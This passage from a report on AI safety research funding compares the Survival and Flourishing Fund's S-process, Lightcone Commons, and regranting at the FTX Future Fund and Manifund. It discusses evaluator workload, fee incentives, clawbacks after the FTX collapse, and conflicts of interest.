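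The funders make the final decision by choosing how much money to distribute according to each evaluator's curves. If they trust Rosa more, they might use hers for $70,000 of the $80,000. They can ignore an evaluator whose judgement seems poor, or back several who disagree with each other. But they settle these budgets only at the end of the round. Until then, even the evaluators have little idea how much any applicant will receive, which is hard on anyone who has to tell an employer whether they are leaving.

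This arrangement suits projects that one evaluator loves and the others ignore, because an evaluator with a budget in the S-process can support a project without anyone else's vote. The Long-Term Future Fund also leaned towards such projects, but by custom.

The S-process is less suited to people who need a minimum sum. An organisation that asks for $100,000 can usually do something useful with $80,000, but a researcher who needs $40,000 to take six months of unpaid leave may have no use for $20,000. Almost all of the grant's value then comes from the second $20,000, and an algorithm that allocates money only by the value of the next dollar would never start funding this person. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing a flat curve that spreads the value evenly over the whole $40,000, but the evaluator's budget may still run out halfway. Individuals should therefore state the smallest grant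 they could use, and evaluators should check before the round ends that nobody has been given only part of that amount.

### Speculation grants as a way in

A speculation grant is a fast grant that one authorised person makes before the full round reaches its decision. SFF gives a number of speculation grantors a budget and lets them choose projects from the applications. The grants get money to projects that can't wait. They also filter entry to the full round, because an applicant normally has to win one before competing in it.

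An evaluator can bypass the filter by adding an application that no speculation grantor supported, if it arrived before the deadline, but must then evaluate it. Evaluators who are already short of time have little reason to do this. When SFF's staff pointed out this exception under *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka softened the wording of the announcement, but said he still wouldn't feel comfortable telling applicants that speculation grants were optional in any meaningful way.

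SFF's speculation grantors approved over $8 million in April and May 2026. That averages about $40,000 for each of the roughly 200 applications in the full round, close to the average grant at the Long-Term Future Fund, though a few large grants may make up much of the total. Even so, a speculation grant could fully fund a project that costs about one person's salary, in which case the slow part of the process would hardly matter.

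An applicant needs to win over only one person to pass the filter, which helps unusual projects, but that person has to be on a particular list of speculation grantors. The evaluators in the S-process can then have very different views, but they mostly choose among projects that speculation grantors already liked.

SFF designed its application for organisations. For example, it includes a question about why the applicant's organisation needs money quickly. An independent researcher would probably have to apply through a fiscal sponsor or as part of an organisation's project. Lightcone Commons takes individuals directly, so it is a better first option for a researcher who can do neither.

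### Nine minutes per application

The 2026 round had about 200 applications, compared with about 120 in 2025. SFF told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work. If an evaluator divided that time equally, each application would get 9 minutes, down from 15 the year before.

SFF required evaluators to skim every application and form an opinion on at least 50. They were supposed to go through all the applications once in an hour, scoring their interest in each from 0 to 4, which allowed 18 seconds per application. The remaining 29 hours would allow about 35 minutes for each of the 50, before subtracting time spent in meetings.

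The extra applications therefore added little to the evaluators' required work, but each application got less attention. An evaluator who assessed 50 applications covered about 42% of the total in 2025 and 25% in 2026. The main track had six evaluators. If they did only what SFF required, they produced 300 assessments, an average of 1.5 per application. With 120 applications, the average would have been 2.5. The process was getting close to one evaluator per project, although it was designed to combine several perspectives.

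Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the six, published his criticisms as *SFF is very suboptimal* during the round. SFC replied underneath and corrected several details.

| Stein-Perlman's complaint | SFC's reply |
|---|---|
| Every evaluator has to deal with every application | They skim all of them but need an opinion on only 50, and can claim the ones they want to investigate |
| Applicants must submit a second application to get a speculation grant | Both are parts of the same form, and the question about urgency is optional |
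| The projects had confusing AI-generated names | Staff chose the names by hand |
| The software regularly deleted changes | The edit log showed one of his notes reverted and three cut short, and he could restore them |
| SFC apparently does not interview its users | It does, though more interviews would be valuable |

The first correction matters most because it makes the workload look less unreasonable. But SFC did not dispute Stein-Perlman's more serious complaints, which were that the required tasks took him much longer than 30 hours, that the software made it hard to move between applications, and that applicants wait five months after the deadline for a decision in a round that runs once a year. Another evaluator from the same round endorsed everything he wrote.

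Evaluators were always likely to exceed the 30-hour figure. Funders give more money to evaluators who persuade them, and persuading them takes time, so an evaluator who stops at 30 hours while the others continue will probably direct less money. SFF can't realistically cap the hours, but it could limit the extra work by capping the length of notes or the number of projects each evaluator covers.

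Stein-Perlman also thought some evaluators had drawn curves that did not match their opinions. One had valued funding beyond $1.7 million at zero for every applicant, then changed some of the curves after Stein-Perlman objected. A commenter who thought they might be that evaluator said the choice made more sense in context. Mistakes at such large amounts hardly affect individuals, who rarely ask for even a tenth as much.

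His complaint about other funders is more relevant to them. He thought evaluators paid too little attention to how long an applicant's existing money would last and to whether Good Ventures, which funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, would fund the project anyway. If it would, the next dollar from SFF achieves very little, however good the project is. Evaluators need to know about an applicant's other funding to draw an accurate curve, so in the S-process disclosing it affects the size of the grant from the start. The software did not make this information prominent, and evaluators were not trained to use it.

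### Who bears the cost of a long form

Stein-Perlman described SFF's application as exceptionally long and believed that it kept some promising projects from applying. He did not think he had read any application in full, and evaluators often worked from AI summaries instead. One commenter, who was used to US National Institutes of Health applications that can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's form much easier, though full of near-duplicate questions.

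SFC answered that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would take evaluators' attention away from the careful ones. This is a real trade-off, but the long form takes a lot of applicants' time. If 200 applicants each spent ten hours on it, they would spend 2,000 hours writing, while six evaluators each working their nominal 30 hours would spend 180 hours on the whole evaluation. Length also deters careless applicants less than it used to, because they can have a language model fill in a long form in minutes, while a conscientious applicant still takes days.

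A better filter would be a requirement that is easy for serious applicants to meet and hard for others, such as a link to earlier work and the name of someone who can discuss it. Newcomers would need an alternative, perhaps a short test task.

Mowshowitz agreed with the specific criticisms but remained positive about SFF overall. The 2026 round had more money, better tools and much better projects than his earlier rounds, and he would have been happy for his choices to receive far more than the round had available. But he has always needed more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, even though he already knew the procedure and many of the applicants. Spending 90 hours instead of 30 raises the average time per application from 9 minutes to 27. He blamed part of the strain on procedures that made evaluators return to every application several times without learning much, and wrote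 that the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications.

Stein-Perlman judged the grants less harshly than his title suggests. He guessed that they achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and he thought SFF did substantial good compared with having no such fund. The evaluators' dispute is mainly about how much more the same money could do, and both men hoped that Habryka's platform would do better.

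### From Lightspeed Grants to Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure had tried a faster version in 2023. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants apply by July 6th*, the application for Lightspeed Grants should take one to two hours, and people who tended to overthink applications could fill it in on a weekly group call. Tallinn was the main funder, and about five evaluators judged the applications. Lightcone chose the evaluators partly for their networks, including whether they knew applicants and their referees. This saves time on vetting, but it puts applicants the evaluators don't know at a disadvantage, as at the Long-Term Future Fund.

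Lightcone Commons has kept the short form. Applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and the logistical details. They can arrange the first three answers however they like and edit them after submission. A researcher doing exploratory work can therefore rewrite the plan if the first experiment fails before evaluators read it, and applicants can promptly report a new job or grant. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* warns against submitting mutually exclusive applications, because different funders might each pay for a different one.

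The platform also drops several of SFF's requirements. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms. Evaluators may keep to subjects they know, skip the meetings, and recommend people who never applied. Habryka expected evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 hours in each quarterly round.

Letting evaluators specialise should produce better judgements in less time, and Mowshowitz planned to skip anything outside his main interests. But an application may fall outside everyone's interests. SFF has at least one evaluator investigate each application in its round. On Lightcone Commons, a screening team reads every application, but an evaluator might not. An applicant who hears nothing encouraging can't tell whether the evaluators disliked the project or never read the application. It would help if the platform told unsuccessful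 applicants how many evaluators had read their applications.

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October and the money normally about a month later. Someone who applied a day late would wait about five months, until around 23 January 2027. A reader complained that waits of two to five months were longer than at other major funders. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed pool of applications and that the average wait would then fall to around two months. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions in two to three weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund's eight-week promise is a reason not to count on that schedule until the platform has met it.

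### Splitting the bill

Each evaluator on Lightcone Commons submits a funding order, which describes how they would distribute money if they were the only funder. An evaluator might fund project Alpha until the next dollar there is only as good as a dollar for Beta, then fund both until Gamma is as good as either. Funders can rank projects in the same way, and can also rank the evaluators. A funder might fund Alice's recommendations until her next one is only as good as Bob's first, then fund recommendations from both.

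When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away overall. Suppose one funder has $8 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while a second has $2 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 as $80,000 and $20,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The project receives $150,000, with the first funder paying 1% of its budget and the second paying $70,000, or 3.5% of its budget.

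The smaller funder could have saved $20,000 by staying out of the round and giving the project $50,000 afterwards. The larger funder would then have paid the whole $100,000, and the project would still have had $150,000. Lightcone Commons describes this on its website as the general problem in non-profit funding, where everyone wants to be last. Sharing in proportion doesn't remove the temptation to wait, but it gives funders an agreed idea of a fair share. A platform where funders can see each other's plans also makes waiting more obvious.

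Individual applicants benefit too, because two interested funders can commit at once instead of each waiting for the other to pay. Funders can revise their budgets until everyone approves the result, and then have two months to pay. Lightcone bars anyone who fails to pay from later rounds and tries to find a replacement funder for the affected projects. Individual applicants would still be wise to keep their jobs until they have a signed agreement.

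The first round depended on such a commitment. Tallinn offered $10 million if others together gave another $10 million. At launch the others had tentatively offered about $14.3 million, including about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, and about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. They could have withdrawn a little over $4 million and still met Tallinn's condition.

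### How a direct grantor gets the money back

For projects that can't wait, funders on Lightcone Commons can give chosen people, called direct grantors, a budget to spend at their own discretion. The funder decides whether to review each grant, have Lightcone's staff go through a checklist, or let the money go out immediately. Other schemes also give individuals budgets, but on Lightcone Commons the later round can refill them.

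If a direct grantor gives a researcher $10,000 in September and the October round allocates $60,000 to the same project, the first $10,000 of that goes back into the grantor's budget. The researcher gets the other $50,000, for a total of $60,000. If the round allocates only $6,000, all of it goes to the grantor, who is $4,000 short, and the researcher keeps the original $10,000. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less to spend. Habryka encourages funders to repay part of the grant when a project narrowly missed funding, and to enlarge the budgets of grantors whose choices turn out well.

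Over time, the rule gives more money to people who correctly predict the round's decisions. A grantor who starts with $100,000, spends everything before each round and gets 80% back can make about $295,000 of grants over four rounds. One who gets half back can make about $188,000. This is an easy way to find good grantors, but it measures agreement with the evaluators rather than success. A grantor who sees promise in a strange idea six months before anyone else will lose money on it, even if the idea eventually works. Funders who want grantors to take such risks should repay some grants a year or two later, based on what the researchers produced.

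Habryka aims for most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. That would be faster than Coefficient Giving's six-week target and close to BlueDot's promise for career transition grants. However, direct grants were to be limited in the first round. Unlike SFF's speculation grants, they are not required for entering the round, so an applicant whom no direct grantor knows waits longer for money but is still eligible.

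### What a percentage fee rewards

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. The platform charges another 3%, whether or not funders use its payment services, and lowers both fees for large funders. A $40,000 grant therefore costs a funder up to $42,000, with $800 for the evaluator and $1,200 for the platform.

If the seven evaluators named at launch directed $20 million between them, they would share $400,000, or about $57,000 each on average. At 60 to 80 hours for a first round, that is roughly $700 to $950 an hour. The actual rate may be lower, because those hours are a minimum and some of the $20 million may not pass through an evaluator. The 2023 scheme paid its five evaluators $20,000 each, however much they directed. Paying evaluators well should attract people with good alternatives, and volunteers at the Long-Term Future Fund struggled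 to find time. But higher pay does not give people more hours. In the summer, Mowshowitz planned a 2026 edition of his annual guide to non-profits for donors, but by 1 December he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he had not had time for it.

A percentage fee also pays evaluators less per hour for assessing small grants. To direct $1 million, an evaluator could recommend one organisation after 20 hours of investigation, or 25 individuals at $40,000 each after four hours on each. The fee is $20,000 either way, but the individuals take 100 hours, so the evaluator earns $200 an hour instead of $1,000. This matters even if evaluators aren't greedy. An evaluator with 30 hours to spend in a round can't assess 25 people properly, and the fee gives them no reason to find more time.

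One remedy would be to pay evaluators a higher percentage on small grants. If they received 5% of the first $50,000 of each grant, evaluating a $40,000 grant would pay $2,000, or $500 an hour in the example. Evaluator fees for the 25 individuals would rise from $20,000 to $50,000, an extra 3% of the money given away. A funder that particularly wants to find overlooked people might consider that worth paying.

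The fee also rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust. This usefully pushes them to explain their reasoning and answer critics, since funders will probably send less money through someone who keeps quiet. But funders choose evaluators long before they can know how the grants turned out, so an evaluator can attract money by writing well or by sharing the funder's opinions. Honest advice can also cost the evaluator money. An evaluator who persuades a funder that $1 million would do more good in a later round gives up $20,000 now and may never get it back.

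### Ratings, AI detectors and the evaluator's attention

Several Lightcone staff members rate each application from one to five stars as soon as it arrives. The screening team also adds subject labels and a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether a language model wrote the text. Evaluators can use the platform's AI tools, with a generous allowance for running language models, and they don't have to follow a set method.

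A reader asked whether the staff would check only for clarity and completeness or would act as a first set of judges. The ratings do not exclude anyone, but they will probably influence many decisions. Lightcone hopes for thousands of applications. An evaluator with 30 hours and 1,000 applications has less than two minutes for each, so most evaluators will start with those rated four or five stars. The staff may come to do what SFF's speculation grantors do, but without committing money to their choices. Lightcone could measure the effect by hiding the stars on a random tenth of applications. If evaluators funded many two-star projects when they could not see the rating, that would mean the ratings were leading them to overlook good work.

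A high Pangram score could mean that the applicant has no real plan and asked a language model to invent one, or that a capable researcher writes poor English and asked a model to improve the text. Evaluators should treat a high score as a reason to look at the applicant's earlier work or talk to them, not as a reason to refuse funding.

SFF's staff added between five and ten AI features for the 2026 round, including one that suggests improvements to evaluators' notes. This tool uses a checklist of seven qualities that the most useful past notes had in common. Habryka had heard that evaluators must follow a rubric and planned to drop it, but SFF's staff said the checklist was only a suggestion. A tool like this is fairly safe, because an evaluator who has already formed an opinion can ignore it. A summary that replaces the application is riskier, because it could leave out the one unusual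 detail that makes a project worth funding.

### When one supporter is enough

Evaluators and funders at Lightcone Commons cannot veto someone else's grant. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to share a platform, and a veto would let the most cautious of them decide for everyone. Without a veto, however, a harmful project is more likely to be funded. If each of seven evaluators has a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a good one, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one recommends it is 52%. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a colleague's negative score could have cancelled that recommendation.

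The real risk should be lower, because evaluators can read and criticise each other's reasoning, and a funder who reads a convincing warning can withdraw. Lightcone can also refuse to pass a grant through its own non-profit or company, although funders may pay the project themselves. For research that could help someone build a biological weapon, it would be sensible to require a specialist's written opinion before any funder commits, which would still leave the final decision with the funder.

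Funders also need to watch for conflicts of interest. Evaluators may recommend anyone, and several of those named at launch, including Habryka, lead organisations in the field. By default, all funders and evaluators can see an evaluator's funding order, which makes blatant favouritism hard to hide from them. But evaluators may use a pseudonym on the platform, so an applicant may never learn that one of them is a rival.

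By default, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor can see an application, and a researcher with a dangerous topic or a private reason for leaving a job may not want so many readers. Stein-Perlman complained that SFF could not handle private grants either. Such researchers may do better with a funder that has one small team.

### The first round and the smaller funds

By the middle of November, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. The decisions came at most about three weeks after the October target, which is good for a new platform coordinating at least eight funders. Grantees who were paid on schedule have had the money for only a few weeks, so nobody can judge the projects yet. Tallinn funds both versions of the S-process, so he is well placed to compare them later. A fair comparison would wait two years, then look at projects of similar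 size from the 2026 rounds, including some that each version rejected.

Smaller, specialised funds have also begun to use the platform. Habryka had decided against separate tracks for particular subjects, but left funders free to invite applications. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* offers one such route, sponsored by the non-profit Ought. Applications made this way also enter the standard round, so applicants get a second chance at funding without filling in another form.

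In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Max Harms (2026) says he plans to make very small grants through the platform from his Corrigibility Research Fund. Corrigibility is the tendency of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. Harms already awards prizes for finished research, with $27,000 given in July and another $48,000 announced in September. These went to about two dozen researchers, or around $3,000 each. Because the work already exists, a prize avoids most of the difficulties of judging a plan and needs no progress reports. But it can't support a researcher while the work is under way, so Harms's combination of prizes and small advance grants makes sense. A fund of this size also has an evaluator who knows the subject well enough to recognise a good $3,000 project, which an evaluator directing millions may never have time to read.

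## Regranting at the FTX Future Fund and Manifund

In regranting, a donor gives individual budgets to people who know the field, called regrantors, and lets each fund projects without asking a committee. Regrantors resemble the direct grantors on Lightcone Commons, except that no later grant round pays them back.

One argument for regranting is that regrantors have local knowledge, such as what a researcher learns about a student by supervising them for three months. A regrantor can also decide after one conversation and offer money to someone who never thought of applying. As in the S-process, a project needs only one supporter.

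Each of these advantages has a corresponding risk. The person who knows the student best is often the student's mentor or friend. Regrantors in San Francisco mostly meet people who live there. A project's only supporter may like it because they missed the flaw that put off everyone else.

### The Future Fund's trial

The FTX Future Fund was part of the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. In February 2022 it invited 21 people to make grants for about six months, typically with budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars each, according to *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*. The fund wanted people with ideas its staff would miss, and tended to prefer those who did not already have easy access to money.

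The trial soon grew. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 100 regrantors with a total budget of more than $100 million, some with individual budgets as small as $100,000. Another group, the grant recommenders, had no budgets but could send proposals through a short form. The fund assigned people to the two groups partly at random.

A regrantor found the project, dealt with the grantee and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff screened the recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. They mostly left judging the project's merit to the regrantor. This division of labour is sensible because the regrantor knows the project and the staff see all the grants. But staff can't easily spot a conflict of interest that a regrantor doesn't disclose.

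The speed mattered to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy, but he also had to answer an offer from a law firm. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he accepted it. Coefficient Giving's six-week target might well have been too slow for him.

By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. The fund had also supported 69 of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call.

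| Size of grant | Regrantors' grants | Regrantors' total | Open call grants | Open call total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 | $2 million | 6 | under $1 million |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 | $7 million | 49 | $12 million |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | $23 million | 14 | $15 million |

Regrantors made nearly all of the fund's small grants, which averaged about $18,000. Many went to students and people learning a new field. Thomas Kwa, for example, received $37,500 for AI safety research.

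Beckstead and colleagues were more excited about regranting than about any other method they had tried. They thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and their staff spent less than half as much time per dollar on regranting as on the open call. They would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor.

These figures are less informative about grants to individuals than they look. Eleven large grants made up about three-quarters of the money, so they largely determine any average per dollar. Grants under $50,000 made up about 6% of the total, so staff could have had doubts about every one of those and still approved of 80% of the grants by value. The time saving also leaves out the hours regrantors spent, which the fund paid for.

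More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, so the fund was getting independent judgements from fewer people than it had given budgets to. The fund thought it was too early to tell whether the new people it had supported would do good work, and planned a more systematic review after the trial ended in the autumn.

The fund kept the regrantors' names private. This protected them from flattery and a flood of requests, but a researcher who did not already know a regrantor had no way to approach one. The open call had let outsiders apply to the fund directly, but in July the fund had no plans to repeat it in the following few months.

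### When FTX collapsed

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they regretted that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

People who had planned around those grants were in trouble immediately. One doctoral student told Reuters he had to leave his Cambridge programme, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Others had received their money and were trying to return it before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the same reporting (ABI, 2023).

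They feared clawbacks, which are legal demands to return money already paid. US bankruptcy law lets a company seek the return of payments it made in the 90 days before filing for bankruptcy, in this case since mid-August. But FTX's lawyers also pursued older payments. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had forwarded $1.5 million of FTX money in May 2022, and it returned $625,000 to the bankruptcy estate two years later.

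Other organisations gave back all their FTX money. *Habryka's quick takes* reported that Effective Ventures US, a charity that hosts other projects, asked the court to approve a settlement of $22.5 million, equal to all the FTX money it had received in 2022. BERI, a non-profit that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX funds.

For most individual grantees, the threat of a lawsuit ended in November 2024. Molly explains in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that this was the estate's deadline for filing claims against grantees, and that anyone it had not sued by then should be safe in the United States unless they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. Court papers for the Effective Ventures settlement had already described lawsuits against many of its smaller grantees as uneconomical. In a comment on the post, a grantee in New Zealand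 noted that the limit there is six years, but doubted that FTX's lawyers would hire local ones to pursue a small grant. Another grantee with a small grant gave the full amount to charity after the deadline passed.

So an individual who received $40,000 probably got to keep it, but spent two years not knowing whether it was safe to spend. There seems to be no public count of individuals who repaid their grants, or of those who never received what the fund had promised.

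Other funders stepped in quickly. Nonlinear, a small non-profit, offered bridge funding of under $10,000 through a form that took less than ten minutes. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, Open Philanthropy invited people to send the proposals they had already written for the Future Fund. But it held these applications to its usual standard, which it expected to rise, and warned that it might reject a sizeable share. It eventually recommended $753,162, about 20 times the size of Kwa's grant, to help affected individuals with career transitions.

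Some grantees hoped that Open Philanthropy would also promise to cover any clawbacks, but it did not expect to. One commenter explained that such a promise could make clawback claims more likely, just as hardly anyone would sue a penniless philosophy student for negligently breaking their leg unless they knew that an insurer would pay.

### Protecting grantees from a donor's failure

Paying the whole grant at the start would have protected individuals best. Suppose a researcher is due $60,000 for a year, in two equal instalments, and the funder fails in the fifth month. The researcher loses $30,000 and has about a month to find other income. If the funder had paid everything at the start, the researcher would have the money, with a modest risk that someone demands it back. However, the funder would give up the control that instalments provide.

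A separate charity could solve most of this problem by holding the full $60,000 and paying it out monthly. The funder could still end the grant early for a good reason, but the researcher's income would no longer depend on the donor staying solvent. The charity would also need reserves from other donors, in case a bankruptcy estate tried to recover the money. GiveWell paid its settlement from unrestricted funds, which protected the charities it had passed the money to.

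The Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for regranting but still could not keep its promises. A regranting programme should let people offer only money that is already in the charity's own account. Grantees should also ask who has the power to approve a grant. The Future Fund's regrantors could recommend grants but could not speak for the fund, so a grantee who had only an enthusiastic email from a regrantor did not yet have good reason to quit a job.

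A researcher who needs $40,000 cannot audit a cryptocurrency exchange, so the programme has to check the donor. It can ask how much of the donor's wealth depends on one company and whether independent accountants have examined that company. These checks may still miss a fraud, which is a good reason to have several donors. The money the field expects from AI fortunes has a similar weakness. A fall in share prices would be much less likely than a fraud to cause clawbacks, but it could stop future payments just as suddenly.

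### Manifund's public version

One of the Future Fund's larger regrants was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. In 2023 Manifold's charity started its own regranting programme, Manifund. It had about $2 million to give away and 14 regrantors, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each.

Donors pay Manifund before it assigns the money to regrantors, so Manifund already holds the money a regrantor offers. This removes one cause of the Future Fund's broken promises. But $1.5 million of the first $2 million came from one anonymous donor, and applicants have to trust that Manifund checked the source of that money.

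Manifund had raised $2.25 million for 2025 when it announced that year's first ten regrantors, each with at least $100,000 to grant. They included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, and Joel Becker of the AI evaluator METR. Manifund mostly avoids choosing people who already make grants elsewhere, because they could often find the money without its help. Ideally, it wants each regrantor to spend at least five hours a month on the role.

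Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund's website, and regrantors can also invite people to post one. A regrantor who likes a proposal offers money and publicly explains why, and other people can comment or contribute. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission. They also handle the fiscal sponsorship, grant agreement and bank transfer, and have done the same for other funders' rounds, as *Find funding fast* describes.

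In 2023 Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and grantee. By 2025 it could, when necessary, get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation. Neither figure includes the wait for a regrantor to notice a proposal, which could be the longest part of the process for someone without contacts. An average time from posting a proposal to payment would be more useful to applicants.

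Manifund's website shows how much each project has raised there and from whom, so regrantors can avoid paying twice for the same work without asking applicants to report it. They still have to ask about money from elsewhere. Publicity also helps grantees raise more. Nanda gave $8,000 to a review of AI safety research, and a post mentioning the grant led Coefficient Giving to fund the rest, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*.

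Publicity is a drawback for some applicants. An early grant helped a doctoral student with medical expenses, and commenters thought such details should be private. One pointed out that a stranger can easily find a grant by searching for the grantee's name if it is unusual. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, wanted almost everything to be public, but estimated perhaps a 30% chance that the policy would change within a year. Manifund still had the policy in early 2025, and recommended that people with sensitive projects apply to other funders. One of those it suggested, the Long-Term Future Fund, has since closed.

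### Where the money went

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million. In the April 2025 to June 2026 cycle, regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2.0 million, an average of roughly $14,000. Ryan Kidd, who runs the mentoring programme MATS, gave someone $500 for emergency travel to a conference. Becker gave $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering.

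But six projects, most of them organisations, received almost half of the money. Five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Manifund advises that the best regrants are usually small and local, because larger funders should already know about an organisation that has raised more than $1 million.

Hobbhahn gave about half of his remaining budget, $25,000, to Lightcone Infrastructure. He admitted that he had wanted to use the money to fund individuals doing research on scheming instead. Busy regrantors probably find such grants hard to resist, because they can decide to support a familiar organisation in minutes, while finding and assessing three unknown researchers takes hours.

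Large grants to organisations also leave less room for independent judgement. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was the first regrantor to fund Timaeus, a new group studying how neural networks develop during training. Rachel Weinberg and Kidd then added money because of his endorsement. This gave the group more money to start with, but three regrantors who rely on one person's judgement are less likely to catch a mistake than three who decide separately. Manifund could ask regrantors to write down their opinion of a proposal before they see what the others have offered.

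Manifund does not tell regrantors to avoid everything that larger funders have rejected, since those funders may have worried about their reputation or made a mistake. Regrantors still sometimes check for adverse selection. For example, Nanda gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who write about AI after concluding that other funders had overlooked it rather than turned it down.

### When one person decides

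Manifund treats having mentored potential applicants as a reason to give someone a budget, whereas Coefficient Giving requires an employee who has mentored an applicant to declare a conflict of interest. Manifund was more excited about Hubinger funding researchers he mentored through MATS than about him funding MATS itself, because the researchers had less money and were less well known. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* praises Nanda for getting to know early-career researchers through his mentoring.

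Both policies make sense for their programmes, since regranting depends on what mentors know. But a mentor may also want the project to continue because their name will be on the paper. It would be safer to let a mentor propose such a grant and have a second regrantor approve it, at least for grants above about $10,000.

Manifund's rules deal mainly with more direct conflicts. Regrantors may fund projects they advise or are otherwise involved in, but staff hold those grants to a stricter standard. Regrantors generally may not pay their own salaries. Staff can veto any grant but expect to defer to the regrantor in most cases. Some regrantors also disclose their connections publicly. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, she mentioned that her employer was working with it on new projects.

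The sharpest criticism in 2023 concerned how Manifund had chosen the regrantors. Chen had given $50,000 budgets to himself and to his wife, Weinberg, who built the website. An anonymous commenter saw no qualification except her relationship to Chen and wondered whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Chen replied that people who build a site for regrantors need to use it with real money, and that he had told the main donor in advance. Others thought $5,000 or $10,000 would be enough for testing. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she had at first told Chen she did not want to do it. But she believed the experience had improved the site and that the money would otherwise have sat in a bank account.

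Telling the donor was right, but it does not help an applicant who wonders whether knowing the founder matters. Chen also answered by inviting people to judge the grants themselves, which they could do because the grants were public. The Future Fund's regrantors were anonymous, so nobody outside it could have raised the question.

Another commenter thought the first regrantors knew too many of the same people, and that the programme would miss good projects in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. A regrantor living in Latin America replied that living there had basically no effect on his choices. Weinberg conceded that the group was concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and regretted that it had so few people in Britain. Manifund now considers geographical coverage when it chooses regrantors, and Becker has since given $150,000 to a research group in Sydney. In its plans for 2026,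 Manifund still wanted more regrantors with contacts in other countries and fields.

### One researcher's six months

Joseph Bloom had worked as an independent researcher for six months when he asked for funding for his interpretability work. In July 2023 Chen and another regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, gave him $25,000, which paid for six more months at a little over $4,000 a month. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Bloom used the time to release SAE Lens, a software library for studying sparse autoencoders, and to work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a set of tools for examining its Gemma models.

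He also collaborated with Neuronpedia, an interpretability website that had received its first funding, $2,500, through Manifund the same month. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's tools. Bloom went on to lead work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

The grant was small, given what followed, and its timing makes it more likely that the money mattered. The Long-Term Future Fund was short of money that summer, so Bloom might have had trouble finding $25,000 elsewhere. On the other hand, he had already worked independently for half a year, and might have continued for a while or done similar research in a job. His case also fits Sempere's finding that people do better with grants for work they have already started.

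An even smaller grant went to Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious. In October 2023 Becker learned that Long was unsure whether to ask the leading AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid him $7,200 for five weeks of research so he would not have to spend the time applying for jobs. Long founded the research organisation Eleos AI a year later and called the grant "absolutely clutch" in his final report. Manifund wants regrantors to follow up with grantees and support them. This gives grantees someone to talk to, but the quality of follow-up depends on how busy the regrantor is.

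### How Manifund judges its own record

Manifund argues that a few successes can justify the whole programme, and its best example is Timaeus. Four regrantors gave the group $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest grant for AI safety. Manifund compares the early grants to shares in a start-up and estimates that they would now be worth $7.6 million, 53 times the original amount. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total.

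The comparison shows that the regrantors found a promising group early. But a start-up's share price eventually depends on customers, whereas the value in this calculation depends on Coefficient Giving's opinion of Resolution, and the estimate is wrong if that opinion is wrong. Manifund also believes that its regrantors' public comments helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Part of the later funding may therefore reflect the regrantors' reputations rather than separate evidence that the work was good.

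Manifund asked Claude, an AI system, to rank its past grants, then drew its list of successes from the top eight. Like Coefficient Giving's profiles of its grantees, this list cannot show how the typical grant turned out. But the names, amounts and reasons for Manifund's grants are public, so an outsider could check a random sample and compare it with proposals on the site that attracted no money, if those are still online.

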